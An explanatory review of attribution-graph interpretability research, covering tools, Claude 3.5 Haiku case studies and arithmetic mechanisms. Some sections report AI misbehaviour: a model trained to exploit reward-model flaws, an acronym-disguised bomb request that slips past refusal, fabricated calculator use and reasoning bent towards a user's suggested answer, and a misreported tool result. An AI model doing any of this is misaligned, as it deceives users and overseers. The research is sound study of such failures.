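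Researchers can calculate weights between features that stay the same for every prompt by multiplying the source feature's decoder vectors by the target feature's encoder vector and leaving out attention. These weights are hard to interpret. In the 18-layer model, a substantial share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. These connections probably have no effect on what the model does.

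### Tools for building graphs of open models

Outside researchers can build attribution graphs for many open models, although Anthropic has not released the software it uses to train its own CLTs. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed the circuit-tracer library, which the company announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Given a model with trained transcoders, the library computes and prunes the graph, displays it for labelling and runs interventions. The website Neuronpedia offers the same tools in a browser, and its users had made over 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint post. The research group EleutherAI has released a separate library called Attribute.

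Training the transcoders takes the most compute, so most users start with existing ones. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists transcoder sets for models with up to 27 billion parameters. Most are per-layer, including those for the largest model, so graphs built with them lack the shorter paths that CLTs provide. The exceptions include a CLT for GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters.

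Researchers can train their own CLTs with CLT-Forge. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report using it to train one with about a million features for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Compressing the model's recorded activity reduced its size from about 20 terabytes to 4.

Some newer tools extend the method. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts transcoders and local replacement models to image generators. The group OpenMOSS has added nodes for attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes Neuronpedia's support for these graphs. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, users can click an attention node to see which pairs of features caused it to attend from one position to another.

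## What have attribution graphs shown inside production models?

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published attribution-graph studies of nine behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku and of a separate model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Claude 3.5 Haiku is far weaker than today's leading models.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" presents selected cases in which attribution graphs worked, and reports that they gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. The paper describes these cases as existence proofs. Each is evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context, but a few selected successes can't show how often the model uses that mechanism elsewhere.

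### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from its training text.

The graph contains both a longer route and a shortcut. In the longer route, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups both raise the logit of "Austin", directly and by promoting a "say Austin" group. The shortcut connects the Dallas features directly to the Austin ones.

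Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer route by suppressing one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals.

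They then built a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and took the California features from it. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the suppression results, because damaging almost any important part of a model can change its answer, but few changes would produce the correct capital of another state. Similar swaps worked with other places, although some needed a stronger intervention when the new features did not represent a US state.

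So the model has a Texas step that can determine its answer, but the swap does not show how much the shortcut contributes when the model runs without intervention.

The full graph also has parts that don't fit the simple explanation. Late in the model, one feature is active when "Austin" is the likely next word, yet it lowers the logit of "Austin". The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence but are unsure of their exact role. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small also lower the logit of the likely answer.

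### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and finding a rhyme only at the end.

In the graph for "rabbit", much of the influence comes from the line break before the second line. At that line break, before the model has written any of the new line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later promote "say rabbit" features, which raise the logit of the final word.

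To find out where the plan takes effect, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem at different token positions. The last word was affected only when they made this change at the line break.

The researchers built a second graph for "like", a word in the middle of the line, to test whether the model planned the line around its rhyme or only stored the rhyme for the last word. In this graph, the same "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which help produce "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose wording that led to "habit" instead. When it rewrote the whole line, it changed the sentence to reach the new ending.

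They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In a poem that began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" changed the second line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line about "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

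The injections show that a feature at the line break can direct a whole line, but not that the model would otherwise have used such a feature in those poems. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. The transcoder may lack the right features for the rest, or the model may not always plan.

### Recognising a name

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku responds with an apology and a statement that it has no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found that "can't answer" features drive this response. These features get input from features active in any dialogue between a user and the assistant, so refusing to answer appears to be the default. "Unknown name" features also promote the refusal.

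The model answers correctly when asked about Michael Jordan. Features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. Turning on the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model produce words such as "Hypothetical".

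The same circuit may explain why the model wrongly attributed a well-known paper to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions that did work had to be very strong compared with normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. An earlier study by Ferrando and colleagues also found features for known and unknown entities that affect whether a model answers, so the evidence for these features is stronger than the evidence for how they interact.

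### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The model seems to have guessed, but the graph is incomplete, and the transcoder may have missed a computation.

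The third prompt asked for the same cosine but added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed the model dividing the suggested 4 by 5 and writing the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Its written reasoning presented the steps in the opposite order. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8.

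A simpler experiment supports this interpretation. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently arrived at the new suggestion. On the square-root problem, the model still reached the right answer, despite some second-guessing.

The graph does not explain why the model used the suggestion at all, because that depends on the model's attention patterns. The researchers also knew roughly what to look for, and finding this kind of reasoning without already suspecting it would be a harder test.

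### A model trained to hide a goal

Marks and colleagues trained the hidden-goal model on documents about a fictional study of flaws in reward models, which developers often use to score answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit flaws that appeared only in the documents.

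Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found one feature that represented the flaws. They presented 100 short questions and statements both as dialogues and as plain text. The feature was active in all 100 dialogues but in only one of the plain texts, a request for a poem about Paris. One of the fictional flaws concerns poems, which may explain this exception. The transcoder's training data contained no dialogues, so it can't account for the pattern.

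The researchers found five related features and tested their combined effect on the model's answers. One flaw the model had only read about was a preference for poems with an added verse about the poem itself. Suppressing all five features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%.

After a question about law schools, the model often advised the user to call emergency services or to vote. In samples of 50 completions, suppressing the features reduced advice to call emergency services from 42% to 6% and advice to vote from 56% to zero.

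The chocolate case was different because the developers had trained the model directly to recommend chocolate. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model said "Chocolate". Ordinary recipe features contributed most to this answer, and the features for flaws contributed only weakly. Suppressing the flaw features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but the direct training seems to have created a second route to chocolate that doesn't depend on the hidden goal.

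The experiment is good evidence that a general goal can influence several behaviours through shared features, but weaker evidence that researchers could find an unknown goal. This is because the training documents described the goal explicitly, and the researchers knew what it was before they started.

### Languages, diagnosis and a disguised request

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed to work across languages, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 remained after pruning in all three graphs. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time, though they had to activate the new features at six times their normal strength.

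There is some evidence beyond individual prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features across languages. The researchers translated paragraphs on many topics and compared the features active in each version. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model.

One prompt described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and the model suggested asking about "visual disturbances". Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem that the model had also represented.

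A second medical graph was much less clear. It contained features for heart failure and for a blocked blood supply to the heart, but the listed symptoms explained little of the blood-supply features' activity. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

Another prompt disguised a request for bomb-making instructions by hiding the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. The model spelled out the word and began to comply, then refused at the start of the next sentence. The graph showed a separate group of features promoting each letter. The model had not combined the letters into a feature for the word before writing it, so nothing had triggered its refusal mechanism.

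The graph also showed "new sentence" features promoting "However", the first word of the refusal. When the researchers set these features to zero and froze attention, the model mostly refused without the "However". When they let attention change, it kept complying. The features help start a refusal, but their main effect is through attention, which the graph leaves out.

The researchers also built graphs for 200 varied harmful requests and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. This is better evidence of a reusable mechanism than one graph would be, though it doesn't explain every refusal.

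Attribution graphs showed several routes to the answer for almost every prompt studied. Even when the model adds two numbers, one set of features estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit.

### Counting characters in a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens instead of individual characters, which makes this harder. If lines run to 80 characters and the current one has 74, an eight-letter word will not fit. To predict the line break, the model needs to know how long the line is so far, how long lines usually are and how long the next word will be.

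The model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Different features are active over different ranges of the running total, so one might respond most strongly around 40 characters and another around 50. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location.

Together, the features divide up a curve, a kind of manifold, that lies in a few dimensions of the residual stream. Each character count has its own point on the curve, and nearby counts have nearby points. Attention heads "twist" the curve, which lets the model compare the current count with the line width and estimate the space left. Later, the model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in separate directions, so that a single straight boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

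The researchers confirmed parts of this account with interventions. They also used it to find "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the model's count and make it break lines in the wrong place.

The line-length study covers only one narrow skill, but it goes deeper than most of the earlier cases because it explains how a whole family of features fits together. The features form a curve that represents the count, whereas a graph of separate features would show only many small pieces of it. The study also explains what the attention heads compute, which an ordinary attribution graph treats as fixed.

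Related findings in open models are mixed. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 410M. It found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks, and that automatically written descriptions of the features can be misleading.

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar) tested whether curves like those in the line-length study appear for other ordered quantities, such as the depth of nested brackets or the size of a number. In two Gemma 2 models and one Qwen3 model, they found simple curves when the model could compute the quantity locally from the tokens. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. The twisting by attention heads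 was far stronger in the Qwen3 model than in the Gemma 2 models.

### Do the findings recur in other models?

Outside researchers cannot inspect the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so in most follow-up studies they look for similar mechanisms in open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has circuits that look similar to Claude's for two-step questions like the one about Dallas. The similarity is encouraging given how much smaller Gemma is, but it doesn't show that the two models rely on each route to the answer to the same degree.

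Rhyme planning has received much more attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* splits planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words that lead up to that word. Claude 3.5 Haiku did both in the rabbit couplet.

The study first tested a much simpler form of planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model that is going to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" must first output "an". Only the largest model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always produced "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an".

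Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had failed, multiplying the features by five greatly improved its performance, while multiplying random features did not. The features had almost no effect on cases that required "a", which the models tend to choose anyway. The models with four and eight billion parameters had the beginnings of the same mechanism, though they often failed.

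The results for couplets differ more from those for Claude. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time and usually started the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending caused attention heads to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

The researchers then suppressed the original rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated features for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is good evidence of forward planning. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach than the original words did. A small minority of couplets showed some signs of planning over short phrases, such as a "say night" feature that became active before "in the night".

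Other studies disagree about where and when planning appears. *What's the plan?* (2026) changed models' rhymes by steering, or adding a chosen vector to a model's activity. Steering worked at the last word of the first line in every model tested, but at the line break in only a few, including Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Even the smallest models showed some planning, which grew stronger with size and with instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests).

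*Where's the Plan?* (2026) instead trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the rhyming word from a model's activity. The probe at the line break clearly outperformed probes at later positions only in the largest Qwen3 model and the largest Llama 3 model. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses, so this is weaker evidence of planning than a successful intervention.

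Rhyme may also be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) found groups of rhyme features in open cross-layer transcoders but no comparable groups for types of computer code or for cooking, so the same experiment could not be run in those areas. Models may still plan there, using representations that these transcoders do not separate into usable features.

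A failure to replicate is hard to interpret when the studies use different tools. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) applies the original rhyme intervention to much smaller open models and compares it with random controls and other kinds of steering. Its transcoders are ten to two thousand times narrower than the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it selects features by what they write to the output instead of tracing them from a finished poem. If such an experiment gives a different result, the cause could be the model, the transcoder or the method of choosing features.

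The evidence so far supports a limited version of the original finding. Many models carry information about a coming rhyme and can use it to choose the final word, but only some commonly store that information at the line break. The open models studied have not clearly shown the strongest claimed effect, in which a planned word shapes the whole line before it.

### Attribution graphs in later system cards

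Claude Opus 4.6 is a much stronger model from February 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, includes two investigations that used attribution graphs. The graphs used crosscoders, which are related to transcoders and represent activity across several layers with one set of features.

In the first case, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but Claude Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model had intended to mislead.

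The graph pointed to a less worrying cause of the wrong report. One route led from the tool's result, through an "ends in 92" feature, towards 492. A stronger route led towards 491 from an "ends in 91" feature that became active while the model was reading the question, before it called the tool. The model had apparently already computed the answer and attended to its own result instead of the tool's. But the behaviour wasn't necessarily harmless, because features for deception and mistakes became active after the model wrote 491, and other methods also suggested that it then represented its statement as false.

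In the second case, which came from training, the model repeatedly calculated the right answer to a geometry problem, 24, but kept writing 48. The training system had mistakenly rewarded 48. Anthropic traced the final answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, which supports the explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

Both graphs helped researchers choose between plausible explanations of a real problem, which is more useful than explaining a behaviour that nobody was worried about. But the card describes no interventions that tested either graph, so the evidence is weaker than for the Texas swap.

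The same card also revisits the carrot couplet. Anthropic fine-tuned a copy of the model, which it called an activation oracle, to describe internal activity in words. Given the activity at the line break, the oracle predicted a punchline about a rabbit. This suggests that information about the rabbit is present at that point in Claude Opus 4.6 too, but it does not show that the model uses it to write the next line. The oracle might also have detected a carrot in the activity and inferred the rabbit from that.

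Later system cards rely more visibly on other methods. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic lists sparse autoencoder features, steering, vectors for emotions and personality traits, and the verbal descriptions, which it warns may contain invented details. It does not list attribution graphs, although the researchers used gradients to estimate which features affected an output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, analyzes the models' internals in two sections, one on automated monitoring of activity and one on awareness of being graded, and has no section on attribution graphs.

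Monitoring features can help find suspicious episodes among many transcripts, but unlike an attribution graph, it does not try to trace the steps that led to the model's action. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts from training, flagged those in which selected features were unusually active, and reviewed the most concerning groups by hand.

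## Why is addition in a production model harder to explain than in a small one?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, gives the right answer to all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. Researchers can compare its addition unusually directly with that of the small network that adds modulo 113, because in both cases they know the right answers and can test every input.

Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They then plotted how active each feature is at the equals sign for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, with one number on each axis. A feature that responds to the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to the last digits appears as a grid of dots. For these prompts, the plot shows every case in which the feature is active at the equals sign.

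### Two routes to 95

The model works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths:

| Step | Last digit | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Read 36 | Ends in 6 | About 30 |
| Read 59 | Ends in 9 | About 59 |
| Combine the two | Ends in 6 + ends in 9 | About 36 + about 60 |
| Describe the sum | Ends in 5 | About 92 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Features for sums ending in 95 take input from both paths and raise the logit of "95". A third path starts from the exact numbers and gives a medium-precision estimate. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers.

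The graph does not show the method taught in school, but the model described that method when Anthropic's researchers asked how it had got 95. It said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

### Why the model needs a lookup step

A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold, so it cannot detect the sum directly from the two numbers.

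Suppose a feature should be active whenever a + b = 5. Its total input is u(a) + v(b), where u and v are the contributions of the two numbers. It has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But the same four contributions can be paired differently:

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

A feature that is active for x + y and z + w must also be active for x + w or z + y, because if the totals for the first two pairs both pass the threshold, the total for at least one of the other two must pass it too. For example, a feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 will also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not add up to 5.

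Lookup features avoid this problem. The feature for "ends in 6 + ends in 9" is active for 36 + 59 and 16 + 29. Swapping the second numbers gives 36 + 29 and 16 + 59, which also add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, so the extra activity does no harm. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can then take input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on.

In effect, the model has memorised an addition table for single digits, which has 100 entries if the order of the digits matters. The small network also needs a nonlinear step to combine its inputs, but it multiplies sines and cosines, so one trigonometric identity covers every pair of numbers.

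### What happened when researchers changed the features

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time, as they had for the acronym. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path and left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the two paths are separate.

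The answers themselves are harder to explain. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which is what it would get by keeping the tens digit and adding the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers. Nothing in the graph explains why the model would add a digit to itself, so the match with 98 may be a coincidence.

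A more specific test worked better. The same lookup feature is active when the model predicts the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the lookup feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected.

The *Polymer* example also shows a limit of the 10,000-prompt test. The feature is active in tables of costs and astronomical measurements too, where the model must first identify that addition is needed and which numbers to add. Nobody has explained how it does this across such varied text. The small network does not have to do this, because all its inputs are sums.

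### A bag of heuristics or a helix?

Before the Haiku study, two research teams had reached apparently opposite conclusions about how open models add. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argued that models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, this neuron and others that follow different rules together favour 158.

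The team needed about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic for one operation. They defined types of rule by hand, such as "the first number is even", and matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts that type applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other prompts generally fell less.

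Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to the small network's algorithm. In the three models they studied, the representation of a number a is close to a generalised helix, which needs only nine values: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each T gives a circle on which positions repeat every T numbers. On the circle for T = 10, 36 is six steps round and 59 is nine. Adding them gives fifteen steps, which end at the same point as five, the last digit of 95. The circle for T = 100 and the straight-line part carry information about size.

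In the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. To test the first part of this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with a different first number and patched in the helix for the original one. At the most effective layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, while patching in the model's actual activity raised it by 8.34.

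They also fitted formulas made of waves to the inputs of 4,587 important neurons, and these formulas gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. But the researchers could not isolate the computation that turns the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities, but say this Clock-like method may be only one of several it uses.

### How far the two accounts conflict

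Both teams studied GPT-J and the similarly sized Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement. Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the neurons' behavior. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a rule, but its activity also forms a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock-like method.

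Some important features in Haiku promote numbers that start with 9 or with 95, which is not a repeating pattern, so waves do not describe everything. Researchers also disagree about whether the parts together form a general method. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that would settle this, in which the model builds the helix for a + b. It could do so by rotation or from a large set of memorised combinations.

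Finding circles in a model's number representations is not enough to decide between these possibilities. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that this periodic structure is universal in language models, but that models with similar representations can work in fundamentally different ways. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that one model may contain both heuristics and exact computation.

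### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found part of the missing step in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The small-network results suggest that it would instead move six steps round a circle of 12, because it represents months on a circle. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114.

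Most of layer 18's contribution to addition comes from 28 of its MLP neurons. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron writes a vector, and the vectors in a group add up to one whose angle represents the sum on that group's circle.

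This helps reconcile the two accounts, because a neuron that looks like an isolated rule can belong to a group that computes one part of a Fourier representation. Each Llama neuron also multiplies two values computed from its input, so the lookup argument for transcoder features does not apply to it directly.

The account is still incomplete. Accuracy with only the 28 neurons fell mostly when both numbers were large, so Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with long periods. They also did not study how the model converts 14 to February.

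Other researchers have found some of the same structure with different tools. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies neurons in an instruction-tuned version of Llama that track the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, as features in Haiku do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports counterparts of the 28 neurons among the features of three open transcoders. Removing the contributions of these features cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The transcoders also contained weaker arithmetic features that matched the neurons less closely. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider these weaker features an artefact of training. A long list of features may therefore make a model's method look more complicated than it is, though they did not test the transcoder for Haiku.

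Longer sums raise further questions, because a model may have to write the first digit before it has worked out the later ones. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied sums of three ten-digit numbers in the open model Qwen3-4B. To write the first digit of 123 + 392 + 136, for example, a model needs the carry from the columns to the right. The tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, which are worth 1.4 and 0.11 hundreds. The total is 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1.

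Wen and colleagues propose that the model makes a noisy estimate of this total and rounds it down. Off-by-one errors would then be most likely when the true total is close to a whole number, which fits the errors they observed. The graph for 36 + 59 cannot show whether Haiku does anything similar, because the whole answer is a single token.

### One formula or a long list

Haiku and the small network both combine several partial answers. The small network is easier to explain because its partial answers all follow one formula and differ only in frequency and strength, and because Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of the output that formula missed.

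Nobody has found a formula that covers Haiku's features. Some respond to last digits, some to ranges and some to leading digits. One promotes "simple" numbers, including small numbers, multiples of 100 and, for unclear reasons, 360. In the 18-layer research model, which is slightly less accurate than Haiku, 2,931 features are prominent in two-digit addition. Most of the connections between them make sense, so the features form a network of rules rather than an unordered collection. But no test shows that the list is complete, and any rule the transcoder never learned would be missing from it.

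A list of rules can also predict mistakes poorly. The problems Llama 3 8B got wrong matched more of its heuristic neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail on problems that matched too few. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong, but calculating that contribution requires running the model. By contrast, the formula for a Pizza network shows in advance which pairs of numbers each circle will handle badly.

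### Mislabelled features

Ameisen and colleagues say they made many mistakes when they first labelled the addition features from examples of ordinary text. They mistook one "ends in 6 + ends in 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, because the text that followed often contained a number ending in 5. They had trouble telling apart rough estimates of different precision. They also could not always tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were just common in the examples.

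The first of these mistakes would have hidden the lookup step, making it seem that the model went straight from two numbers to the last digit of their sum. The researchers caught it because they could plot the feature's activity for all 10,000 pairs. No such plot can cover every harmful request or unfamiliar name. Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling errors to be worse in those cases, and suspect that labels such as "unknown entity" and "harmful request" group together features that do different jobs at different stages.

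## What do attribution graphs leave out?

An attribution graph can lack the step a researcher most wants to explain, even when every label in it is right. Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they succeed on about a quarter of prompts, and they say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### How much of the computation the graphs cover

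Without error terms, the best replacement for the 18-layer research model matched the original's next token on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested it only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it would probably match more often on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

Transcoders reconstructed the MLP layers' output with a normalised error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features.

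Two scores measure how much the error nodes in a graph matter. The replacement score is the share of all influence on the output that originates at the prompt's tokens instead of at error nodes. The completeness score is the share of a node's direct inputs that does not come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more influential nodes given more weight.

The made-up "DAG" graph shows the difference. The token "Digital" has an influence of 0.6 on the output and the error node has 0.4, so the replacement score is 0.6. For completeness, the output gets 90% of its direct input from the token and the "say D" feature, and the feature gets 62.5% of its own input from the token. The output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so the score is

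(1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.625) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.78

Completeness is higher because it counts the edge from the feature to the output as fully explained, even though an error node produced part of the feature's activity.

Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for one example graph from the 18-layer model. The paper shows averages only as curves in its plots. A graph for the same prompt built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The two graphs are about equally complete at each step, but much less of the second traces back to the prompt. One likely reason is that graphs from per-layer transcoders have longer paths, so error nodes can enter at more points.

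Pruning lowers the scores further, because the influence of a removed node counts as error. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. The simplified diagrams in the published case studies are even smaller, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because they often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate a maths problem.

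An attribution graph holds attention fixed, so it could score 1 on both measures and still not show why the model attended to one word instead of another.

### Why the model attended where it did

The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on a text about Aunt Sally shows only that the model copied "Sally" from the earlier mention, not how it found the right name. Researchers had already worked out how induction heads do this in small models. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards in this case.

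The graph for a multiple-choice question has the same problem. Haiku answers "B" when asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but leaves out the more interesting step, how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Kamath and colleagues developed a way to fill this gap, called QK attribution. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is the query multiplied by the key, and both are linear functions of the residual stream. If a sparse autoencoder splits the stream at each position into features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

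score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W uⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and vᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending position, bⱼ and uⱼ are the activation and direction of a feature at the position it might attend to, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs. Researchers sort the pairs by size and examine the largest.

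They also need to know which heads carried each edge. This is hard in an ordinary attribution graph, because the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore put features at every layer, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in a row. Head h then contributes

aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ Oₕ Vₕ vₛ) × attention share

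to the edge from source feature s to target feature t, where Vₕ and Oₕ are the head's value and output matrices.

This solution takes its features from autoencoders instead of transcoders, so influence through the MLP layers is no longer linear, and the calculated effects may hold only for the exact prompt analyzed. One alternative kept the transcoders and another replaced the attention layers, but in both, errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs.

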